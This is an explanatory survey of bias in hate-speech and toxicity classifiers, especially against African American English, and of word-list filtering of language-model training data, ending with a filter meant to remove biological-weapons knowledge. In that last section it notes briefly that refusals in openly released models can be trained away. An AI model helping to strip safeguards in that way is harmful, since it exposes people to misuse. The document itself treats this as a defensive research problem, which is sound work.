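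HateCheck is better at exposing weaknesses than at certifying that a filter works. Its test sentences are short, in English, and have no surrounding conversation. The four systems originally tested handled reclaimed slurs badly. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages but dropped reclaimed slurs because most of those languages had no direct equivalent.

### Hate without slurs or swear words

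Perspective also caught 85% of HateCheck's implicit insults, such as "I'd rather die than date" followed by a group's name. All of these insults name their target, so Perspective may have been reacting partly to the name. Much implicit hate contains fewer cues that a classifier can detect.

Researchers built three datasets in this period to study such text. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which was assembled from 44,671 posts. About a third came from Reddit (mostly from offensive joke forums), another third from existing Twitter datasets, and the rest from extremist sites and banned forums. Raters marked whether each post was offensive, which group it targeted and what it implied. For example, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified. A model trained on the corpus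 was fairly good at recognising offensive posts but poor at writing out what they implied.

The corpus has weaknesses as a test of implicit hate. Offensive jokes often share a form that a classifier can learn, and *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) found that 31% of the posts were questions leading up to a mean joke. The corpus also repeats the imbalance in the Wikipedia data, as more than 93% of its mentions of Jewish people are toxic.

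ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets from American hate groups and used word lists to exclude tweets rather than select them. They discarded every tweet that contained a Hatebase term or a listed swear word, along with those that the Davidson team's classifier labeled offensive. Raters labeled 4,909 of the remaining tweets as implicit hate and 13,291 as not hateful. The researchers sorted the implicit hate into six main kinds: white grievance, incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. They later added more examples of the rarer kinds.

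Their comparison of datasets helps explain why older classifiers struggled. About 70% of the hateful tweets in the Davidson dataset contain a swear word, compared with 3% of those in their own. Training a classifier on the Davidson tweets therefore does little to teach it anything subtler than swear words. One tweet that a model missed calls infrastructure "the white man's game". No single word in the phrase is abusive, so a reader has to infer the insult to everyone else.

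The table below gives error rates on the hate-group tweets, calculated from the precision, accuracy and share of hate caught that ElSherief and colleagues reported.

| Classifier | Implicit hate missed | Non-hateful tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson team's classifier | 51% | 42% |
| Perspective | 39% | 35% |
| Word-counting model trained on these tweets | 32% | 24% |
| BERT trained on these tweets, with extra paraphrases | 27% | 20% |

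Perspective flagged 61% of the implicit hate and 35% of the tweets that weren't hateful, so it only weakly distinguished the two. Training on the right kind of text helped a good deal, but BERT was only moderately better than a model that mostly counts words and short phrases. The researchers examined 100 hateful tweets that the best model missed and found coded symbols, irony, idioms and insinuations that depend on background knowledge. Group names remained the easiest thing for models to learn even after the researchers had removed the slurs, and many of the harmless tweets that models wrongly flagged contained words such as "Jew" and "Black".

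Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) generated balanced data for *ToxiGen* to try to stop classifiers from associating group names with harm. They gave the language model GPT-3 example sentences about 13 minority groups, some neutral and some subtly hateful, and had it write more of each kind. It produced 274,186 statements, with nearly equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones for every group. Only 1.8% contain a slur or swear word. For about 5% of the statements, the team steered GPT-3 towards hateful text that an existing classifier would score low for toxicity and harmless text that it would score high.

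Training on ToxiGen improved two existing classifiers on three datasets of human-written text. The AUC of one, HateBERT, rose from 0.60 to 0.67 on the Latent Hatred tweets and from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's own test set, so most of the improvement did not carry over to human-written text.

ToxiGen's labels also need care because they record what the team asked GPT-3 to write. In a sample of ordinary output, human raters agreed with only 68% of the "toxic" labels. Wrong labels may explain some of the ToxiGen hate that Perspective missed in the 2025 audit *Lost in Moderation*, though hardly most of it. Perspective flagged very few of ToxiGen's harmless statements in that audit, even though nearly all of them concern minority groups. By then, mentioning a group rarely triggered Perspective, but it still missed most hate of this kind.

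### The closure of Perspective

Nobody will be able to repeat these tests on Perspective after 31 December 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool and is not helping users move to another one.

At its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times. It was free, which also made it popular with researchers. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other classifiers with it, 61 used it to grade the output of language models, and 50 used it to measure the tone of online discussion. Most of the rest used it to filter training data.

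Results were difficult to compare over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a record of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a ranking of 37 language models changed. Jigsaw's comparison of its first and sixth models is a rare case where readers know which versions produced the scores.

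Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including HateCheck and Dixon and colleagues' template sentences. The archive will let researchers compare new classifiers with Perspective as it was between May and August 2026. It can't show how Perspective would have scored a sentence outside the archive, so nobody will be able to swap "deaf" for another word and see how the score changes, as Hutchinson and colleagues did.

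The causes of the remaining biases may also stay unknown. Jigsaw has not fully documented who its raters were or how they worked, and Hartmann and colleagues have asked it to release the models and rating guidelines. They add that Jigsaw published more about its system than its commercial competitors did about theirs, so Perspective's long record of known flaws does not mean it was worse than competing systems.

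Jigsaw's labels will remain in use after the service ends. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on the labelled comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Its developers warn that it tends to score swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

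## Dialect: why classifiers flagged African American English, 2016 to 2022

Jigsaw could reduce false alarms over "gay" by listing the word and collecting harmless sentences that contained it. A dialect is harder to list because it affects spelling, grammar and vocabulary. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English the two sentences mean the same thing, because "his ass" can stand for "him".

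Researchers collect tweets by searching for listed words, which brings in a lot of African American English (AAE), most of it with swear words. Annotators who don't know the dialect label these tweets offensive. A classifier trained on the labels learns to treat features of AAE as signs of harm, and then flags tweets that even the annotators considered harmless.

### Estimating dialect from tweets

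Nearly all the evidence for this account relies on one method of estimating dialect. Twitter did not record its users' race or dialect, so Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, used location instead. They took 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million American users posted with coordinates in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the racial makeup of the surrounding census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, then averaged these figures for each user.

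They then fitted a model with four vocabularies, one each for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods. The model treats every tweet as a mixture of the four. For each word, it estimates the probability that the word came from vocabulary *k*, roughly as follows:

P(*k*) ∝ *f*ₖ × (*n*ₖ + 10*p*ₖ) / (*n* + 10)

Here *f*ₖ is how common the word is in vocabulary *k*, *n* is the number of other words in the tweet, *n*ₖ is how many of those the model currently assigns to *k*, and *p*ₖ is the group's share of the author's neighbourhood. If a tweet has ten other words, eight of them assigned to the Black vocabulary, and the author's neighbourhood is 30% Black, the second factor is (8 + 3) / 20, or 0.55. If the neighbourhood is 90% Black, it is 0.85. The neighbourhood's makeup therefore has as much weight as ten words, about the length of an average tweet in the sample. The model repeats these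 estimates hundreds of times, until the vocabularies stabilise.

Researchers who apply the finished model to other tweets usually have no location data, so the result depends only on the words. They typically label a tweet AAE if the model gives the Black vocabulary a probability above a cut-off, often 80%, and "white-aligned English" if the white vocabulary meets the equivalent test.

The estimate picks up real features of the dialect. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that linguists had linked to AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't". All but one were associated with the Black vocabulary, 13 of them by a factor of 100 or more. The model processes each word separately and has no information about grammar, yet constructions such as "I be tripping", where "be" marks a habitual action, were 12 times as common in the tweets of users it identified with AAE as in those of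 white-aligned users.

It is still a rough proxy, as its creators acknowledged. Many Black Americans don't use AAE, some other people do, and people who shared their location in 2013 were not typical users. The number of tweets counted as AAE also depends heavily on the cut-off. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) used a cut-off of 60% and found 1,265 AAE tweets in one popular dataset. Zhou and colleagues assigned each tweet its most probable dialect and counted 8,260 among the toxic tweets alone.

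A more serious problem is that a tweet may count as AAE partly because it contains a swear word, and a classifier may then flag it for the same word. The words the dialect model links most strongly to AAE include respelled swear words such as "bxtch". Garg and colleagues warn that the model may have picked up the same negative word associations as toxicity classifiers, and they prefer dialect labels from people.

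### What keyword sampling collects

The Davidson tweets, a 2017 dataset built with Hatebase terms, show how a search can favour one dialect. Davidson, the dataset's lead author, later examined the problem with Bhattacharya and Weber in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). Hatebase supplied about a thousand search terms, but Twitter users wrote some far more often than others, and several of the most used terms were common in AAE. At Halevy's cut-off, about a fifth of the Davidson tweets count as AAE.

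Most of these studies also use a set of about 100,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018. They began with a random sample and added tweets that had a negative tone and contained Hatebase terms. Only about 1% of the Founta tweets are AAE by the same measure.

Searching for offensive words also brings in AAE tweets that contain them and leaves out most everyday conversation. Halevy and colleagues found that annotators had labeled 98% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson set as harmful, compared with 80% of the other tweets. In the Founta set, the shares were 84% and 26%. A classifier trained on either set gets very few examples of harmless AAE, much as Jigsaw's early models were trained on few harmless comments containing "gay".

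Sap and colleagues measured the correlation between Perspective's toxicity score and the probability that a tweet was in AAE, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.45 for the Founta tweets and 0.31 for the Davidson tweets, but only 0.06 for 100,000 random tweets from Blodgett's collection. The classifier and the method of estimating dialect were the same each time, so the difference must come from the choice of tweets.

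### Labels from people who don't know the dialect

Sap and colleagues found similar correlations between AAE and the annotators' labels. In the Davidson set, the correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" but −0.06 with "hate speech". In the Founta set, it was 0.35 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". To see whether a single word was responsible, they removed the tweets containing each word in turn and recalculated. Almost every correlation remained, but the one with "hateful" fell to 0.05 without the tweets that contained the "-a" spelling of the n-word, a reclaimed slur that Black speakers often use as a friendly term for another person.

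These correlations would also appear if the AAE tweets really were more offensive. To test whether annotators were misjudging them, the team had three groups of crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. The first group saw only the tweets, the second also saw the likely dialect, and the third saw the tweets with the author's likely race. Five people in each group rated every tweet. The table shows the percentage of AAE tweet ratings that were "offensive".

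| What workers saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%.

Besides the dialect or race, the second and third groups were given instructions explaining that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. The examples of words that are harmless in AAE were the n-word in its "-a" spelling and the suffix "-ass". Workers may partly have been following this advice, or trying not to seem prejudiced. The experiment is good evidence that a few sentences of guidance change how people label AAE. It can't establish which labels are right, and the team did not train a classifier on the new labels to see whether it made fewer errors.

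The labellers' backgrounds and beliefs probably matter too. About three-quarters of the workers in the experiment were white. Nearly half of those who labelled the Founta tweets were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues questioned whether all of them understood English well enough. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap's group in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

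### From labels to errors

Sap and colleagues trained one neural classifier on each dataset and compared its errors by dialect.

| Training data | Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets | Wrongly classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta tweets | Wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson tweets | Wrongly classed as neither hateful nor offensive | 1.1% | 7.9% |
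| Founta tweets | Wrongly classed as normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were harsher on African American English than on white-aligned English. The last row is a little misleading because some of the tweets wrongly classed as normal were spam.

The 46.3% that later papers often quote is easy to misread because it is a share of all AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled "offensive", including those they had labelled "hate speech". The published rates add up to the classifier's overall error only if the figure is calculated this way. Few AAE tweets in the Davidson set have a harmless label, so tweets labelled hate speech probably outnumber harmless ones among these tweets. Many of the errors may be hate speech that the classifier put in the milder "offensive" category. The 26.0% for the Founta tweets has the same weakness.

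Halevy and colleagues avoided this problem by merging the harmful labels, so that only harmless tweets could produce false positives. A simple classifier trained on the Founta tweets flagged 23.5% of harmless AAE tweets and 3.6% of other harmless tweets. The gap is still large, but the 23.5% is only four of 17 tweets. The keyword search that helped cause the bias also left very few harmless AAE tweets in the test set.

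Annotators had already judged these tweets harmless, so a false positive means that the classifier was stricter than the annotators and can amplify a bias in their labels. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) add in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that the measured false positive rates may be too low. If annotators wrongly labelled some harmless AAE tweets toxic, a classifier that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

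Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets gave tweets by Black authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. This comparison doesn't use the dialect estimate, so circularity can't explain it. The gap was smaller than the one between dialects (38.7% and 18.5%), partly because many Black authors write little or no AAE.

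### The same test on five datasets

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the problem was specific to one or two datasets by adding three more to the Davidson and Founta tweets. The first came from a search for 17 terms that its creators considered hateful. The second included some of the same tweets, relabelled by feminist and anti-racism activists. Researchers collected the third using ten keywords and phrases and labelled it for harassment. The team trained the same kind of simple word-counting classifier on each dataset, then applied each classifier to tweets by users whose language the Blodgett model strongly associated with Black or white neighbourhoods.

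| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 search terms | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Activists' labels | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson tweets | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson tweets | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Harassment data | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta tweets | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
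| Founta tweets | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The activists' labels led to one of the larger gaps, so choosing annotators with relevant expertise was not enough to prevent the bias. The only label applied clearly less often to African American English tweets was "racism", by the classifier trained on the first dataset, which applied it to fewer than 1% of tweets in either group. Most of the racist examples in its training data were anti-Muslim.

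Black-aligned tweets contained the "-a" spelling of the n-word 15 times as often as white-aligned ones (2.25% against 0.15%), and "bitch" about three times as often (1.7% against 0.5%). When the team then compared only tweets that shared a particular word, most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the "-a" spelling, the classifier trained on the Davidson tweets labelled 58% of the Black-aligned ones hate speech, compared with 65% of the white-aligned ones.

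The researchers concluded that the bias tended to persist. But counting either harmful label as a flag, the Davidson and Founta classifiers each flagged at least 99% of tweets containing either word, whichever group wrote them. Dialect therefore made almost no difference to whether the classifiers flagged these tweets, though it could still affect which harmful label they assigned.

Those two words explain at most about a quarter of the overall gap. The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of all Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, the words' greater frequency in Black-aligned tweets would explain only about 3.3 points. Other swear words, harmless features of AAE and real differences in content must explain the rest, but this study can't separate their effects.

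### Swear words and grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, investigated which features of AAE cause the flags. They trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson tweets and another on the Founta tweets. They then used software to replace the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning, and compared the classifications before and after.

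| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson: hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta: hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Replacing swear words cut the total share of tweets flagged from 99% to 66% for one classifier and from 96% to 57% for the other, so more than half still got a harmful label. For example, both classifiers flagged "Brittany dry ass" and the edited version, "Brittany dry butt". Some of the remaining flags may be due to errors by the replacement software, which both removed every swear word and kept the meaning in only 78% of the 50 tweets the researchers checked by hand.

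Harris and colleagues also looked for four groups of grammatical features: auxiliary verbs such as "finna" (about to), markers such as the habitual "be", markers such as "ain't", and sentence patterns such as double negatives. The classifiers gave harmful labels to tweets with these features about as often as to AAE tweets in general. For example, the Davidson classifier labelled 28.5% of all the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 25.4% to 28.7% across the four grammar groups.

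This result doesn't rule out grammar as a cause. The study compared AAE tweets that had a listed feature with a collection made up entirely of AAE tweets, many of which probably had other features of the dialect. If AAE grammar raised the scores of all these tweets, the two groups would still look alike. A better test would change only the grammar, such as by rewriting "he be working out" as "he usually works out", and the researchers recommended a direct comparison of this kind. The study also had no white-aligned tweets, so it measured how many flags on AAE tweets depend on swear words but couldn't measure how much of the gap between dialects they explain.

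Word choice and annotation bias work together, because a swear word leads to a flag only if annotators have labelled tweets containing it as harmful. If they had recognised "his ass" as a pronoun, the classifier would have had examples of "ass" used harmlessly. Sampling makes the problem worse by filling the dataset with tweets that contain swear words.

### Could the tweets really be more offensive?

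If offensive language means swear words, the counts by Davidson and colleagues show that AAE tweets in these samples are labeled harmful more often at least partly because they contain more of it. The Davidson dataset's "offensive" category includes tweets with offensive terms even when those terms are acceptable in context, so a higher rate of that label for AAE may be accurate.

The harder question is whether AAE tweets contain more real abuse. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect, and noted that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson and colleagues expected more racist speech in white-aligned tweets, because Black people are often its targets, but could not rule out real differences in how often the two groups of tweets contained the other harms. Harris and colleagues argued that few of their AAE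 tweets could be hate speech, because the tweets were still up on a moderated platform. That argument depends on how good Twitter's moderation was, which outsiders could not check.

If AAE users posted more abuse, a fair classifier would flag more of their tweets overall, but it would not flag a larger share of their harmless ones. False positive rates are therefore better evidence of bias than overall flagging rates. This evidence is still limited, because the test sets contain few harmless AAE tweets and some of the labels may be wrong.

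*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested how language models continued AAE and white-aligned tweets. Automatic scoring rated the continuations of AAE tweets as more toxic, but human raters who read 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect found similar levels of toxicity. This supports the view that automatic scores exaggerate the difference, though the evidence is indirect because the raters judged the models' writing rather than the tweets.

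Software also handles AAE badly in tasks unrelated to offensiveness. Blodgett and colleagues found that a popular language identification program classed 13.2% of tweets by AAE users as not English, compared with 7.6% of tweets by white-aligned users. They read 300 tweets that such programs had rejected as not English, and only three were clearly in another language.

No dataset at the time combined the writer's race, the dialect of the text and a judgement of harm by AAE speakers. Researchers could show that classifiers made more errors on AAE, but without such a dataset they couldn't say how much of the difference in overall flagging rates was due to error.

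### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Xia and colleagues tried adversarial training, which discourages a classifier from using a particular kind of information. One part of their system, the encoder, turns a tweet into a list of numbers, and a second part predicts the harm label from those numbers. They added a third part, the adversary, which tries to tell from the same numbers whether the tweet is AAE. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the other two parts to minimise

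*a* × (error on the harm label) + (1 − *a*) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50%)

The second term is smallest when the adversary does no better than random guessing. The team set *a* to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

On the Founta tweets, the share of AAE tweets wrongly classed as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On the Davidson tweets, the share wrongly classed as offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. The researchers considered the second result an unfair test because annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. The system could hide dialect only up to a point, after which further training also sharply reduced its ability to recognise hate speech.

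### A second opinion on AAE tweets

Halevy and colleagues instead added a second classifier for AAE, which they first trained on a large collection of unlabelled AAE tweets. When their general classifier flagged a tweet that appeared to be AAE, the second classifier made the final decision. On a combination of four datasets, the false positive rate for AAE tweets fell from 30.0% to 27.7%, which is within the normal variation between training runs. AAE tweets were still 2.8 times as likely as others to be flagged.

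The researchers examined 17 tweets classed as AAE where the system's output disagreed with the labels, and judged that the annotators were wrong in six cases. One of these tweets describes life in the ghetto and eating cottage cheese three times a day. Annotators had labelled it toxic, so when the system classed it as harmless, the benchmark recorded a miss. The system therefore lost some of its score for correcting the bias it was designed to correct. The dialect estimate caused errors too. One of the 17 tweets, about Muslim divorce in India, was full of text-message abbreviations that the model had mistaken for AAE.

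### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues used the Founta tweets to compare ways of fixing the classifier with a way of fixing the labels. In one method, they trained the main classifier alongside a simple model whose only input was the dialect estimates. The simple model captures whatever dialect can predict, so the main classifier is less likely to rely on dialect. They discarded the simple model after training. In another method, they trained only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a classifier to label, on the theory that easy tweets teach it shortcuts.

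To correct the labels, the team had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English, using four example pairs as a guide. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

The first column below gives false positives on AAE tweets. The other two give the share of tweets flagged in a sample from people who had stated their race.

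| Method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training with a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Training on the hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Correcting the labels worked best on both tests. It narrowed the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 to 3.7 points. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives on AAE but left the gap between authors almost unchanged.

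The comparison somewhat favours relabelling because the team changed AAE labels only from toxic to harmless, so a classifier trained on them was bound to flag less AAE. The published results include no miss rate by dialect, so they don't show whether the classifier also missed more abuse written in AAE, which is the important question. Its overall score for detecting toxic tweets fell by less than a point, but that score is not a reliable guide because the test labels had the same biases as the original training labels.

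The translations also often removed swear words. For example, GPT-3 turned "if I forget about yo ass" into "if I forget about you". Relabelling therefore partly taught the classifier that swearing can be harmless in AAE, much as the written guidance had taught Sap's annotators.

Zhou and colleagues warned against using the method in real systems because GPT-3 had probably learned from little AAE and could introduce toxic language. They recommended recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the data. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) still found bias against AAE expressions in most of the tools they tested.

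## Word lists used to clean training data, 2019 to 2026

When AOL's software rejected "Scunthorpe", people in the town noticed and complained. But the author of a web page hears nothing when a developer deletes it from a language model's training data, and the page itself stays online. Users of the finished model may find that it handles some subject or dialect badly, but they have no way to trace the problem to a word list.

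Filtering training data changes what a model can learn, whereas filtering posts controls which messages people can read. Removing a bad entry from the list doesn't change an existing model unless its developer trains it again.

### One listed word removes a page

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a large public collection of web text used to train the language model T5. Its creators began with an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They removed very short pages, pages that language-detection software gave less than a 99% probability of being in English, and pages containing any word from the list Shutterstock had compiled for search suggestions.

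Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured the list's effect by comparing C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%. Those pages held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), or 21%. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that remained.

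A rule that removes a text for containing a single listed word is more likely to remove long texts. It can remove a long medical article because of one sentence. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and listed words are scattered at random, a 500-word page has a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a 5,000-word page has a 39% chance.

To find out what the deleted pages were about, Dodge and colleagues used software to sort 100,000 of them into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some groups consisted of hate speech, but the list clearly also removed many pages that its users had no reason to remove.

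The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity term and calculated how strongly each was associated with deletion:

association = log [ P(term and deletion) / (P(term) × P(deletion)) ]

The result is zero if pages with the term are deleted at the average rate and positive if they are deleted more often. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored highest, well above words for racial and ethnic groups. In a sample the researchers read, 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. These included pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

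The list affected even T5's vocabulary, the fixed set of pieces into which the model splits text. T5's developers built this vocabulary largely from C4. Filtering had removed every C4 page containing the word "sex", so the vocabulary has no entry for it, and T5 splits it into "s" and "ex".

### Deletions by dialect

Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with Blodgett's model, which is based on tweets. The list removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. One likely reason is that the list includes the "-a" spelling of the n-word.

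As with the toxicity classifiers, some of the gap could be circular, because the same swear word may lead the model to class a page as AAE and the list to delete it. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check. Three native speakers of AAE read pages that the model had classed as AAE, and they found features of the dialect more often in the deleted pages than in the surviving ones. The list did remove AAE disproportionately, but the accuracy of the 42% figure depends on the accuracy of the dialect estimate.

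Filtering with the list reduced the frequency of all 17 AAE constructions that separate software can detect by grammar rather than vocabulary. Sentences without "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most common construction before filtering and much less prominent afterwards.

### What the list left in

The list also left some harmful text in C4. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, searched C4 for toxic language in two ways. A set of offensive terms matched 0.01% of documents, while a trained classifier found toxic language in 5.75%, or about 21 million documents. The two methods gave similar results in OSCAR, another web corpus, at 8.97% and 9.58%.

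The list had clearly worked as a word filter. C4 contained just 47 uses of offensive terms that don't refer to minorities, in more than 150 billion tokens. It is less clear how much harmful text remained. The classifier scored each sentence separately, and a single flagged sentence made the whole document count as toxic. A typical C4 document has 227 tokens, or perhaps a dozen sentences. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in 200, it would mark about 5.8% of twelve-sentence documents as toxic even if none of them were. The 5.75% flag rate therefore shows that the classifier and the word list disagree about C4, but it is weak evidence that 21 million documents are harmful.

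Some listed words remained in C4 because their spelling was altered. Deas and colleagues found pages containing "fuk" and a swear word partly replaced by asterisks, neither of which matches an entry on the list.

### How little AAE large corpora contain

Deas and colleagues applied the same dialect model to 12 collections used or intended for training language models. The table gives the results for some of them.

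| Corpus | Documents classed as AAE |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

The researchers treated FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, as a baseline, so they give the range as 0.007% to 0.18%. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) repeats this range and attributes the shortage to filters that "disproportionately scrub" the dialect. The original researchers are more cautious about the cause, and their figures support that caution.

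In C4, the word list cut the number of AAE documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, close to the 42% in the earlier study. Yet without the list, AAE would still have made up only about one document in 900. RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, has the highest share, but that is still only about one in 550, with a wide margin of error. The gap between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu suggests that filters can make a small share far smaller, but most of the shortage exists before any of these filters runs.

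The study also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on text from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of them gave AAE a lower average score than white-aligned English, which makes them more likely to discard it. The study didn't apply a cut-off, so it doesn't show how many documents each filter would remove. Among kinds of AAE, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of everyday conversation higher than both tweets and rap lyrics. But few such transcripts are online, and the researchers concluded that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

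The true shares are probably lower still. The three readers checked C4 pages that the dialect model rated at least 50% likely to be AAE, and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. The model did worst on the pages it rated most likely to be AAE. Readers agreed with it on 44.7% of pages rated 50% to 60% likely, but on only 23.0% of those rated above 90%. Many of the pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The readers also thought that a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the pages in the filtered corpus that did have features of AAE. Some of these came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.

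Documents classed as African American English (AAE) are a small share of Dolma, but there are more than three million of them. Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on filtered text would perform poorly on writing by and about minorities, but they didn't train models with and without the list to test this. They advised against using word lists to filter web text at all.

### A list for dangerous biology

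In a later project, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a word list to create models that knew little about biological weapons. They wanted to release models that anyone could download and modify. Training a finished model to refuse questions about these weapons offers limited protection, because a user with a copy can train the refusals away, so the researchers removed the relevant text before training. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used papers on closely related subjects, such as virology, chosen by experts.

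They didn't write the list by hand. They wrote instructions for a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and applied them in three steps:

1. The model read 15,231 of the papers and extracted scientific terms that would be rare in ordinary text.
2. It judged whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk.
3. The researchers kept a term only if the chosen papers accounted for at least 40% of its uses across those papers and a set of general biology papers.

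This left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral assembly" but also "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". The C4 list lacked the safeguard that the third step provides, since nobody had checked how often "sex" appears in harmless pages before using the word to delete pages.

A document with two or more listed terms went to a second filter, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. (One sentence in the paper implies that the threshold was more than two terms.) The other documents, 91.58% of those in the main training phase, went straight into the training data.

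### The arithmetic of two stages

Filters in sequence divide the work. The list is cheap enough to run on everything, and the classifier can use context to rescue harmless documents that the list has flagged. The share of target documents that the whole system catches is

share caught = (share the list finds) × (share of those that the classifier also flags)

If each stage catches 90%, the system catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. For example, suppose a million documents include 10,000 targets, and the list also flags 75,000 harmless documents, 80% of which the classifier clears.

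| | List alone | List, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents removed | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| Target documents missed | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Harmless documents removed | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| Precision | 10.7% | 35.1% |

The classifier prevents 60,000 wrongful deletions but misses 900 more harmful documents. A developer could catch some of those 900 by lowering the classifier's threshold. But the classifier never receives the 1,000 documents that the list missed, so even a perfect classifier would let the system catch only 90% of harmful documents.

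O'Brien and colleagues report that the list missed only about 2% of the target documents in their test. Its miss rate on the web is probably higher. Most of the target documents were papers from the collection that had supplied the list's terms, or rewritten versions of those papers. The rest were web pages that the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Adding these pages raised the share found from 98.02% to 98.21%, the increase expected if the list found every one.

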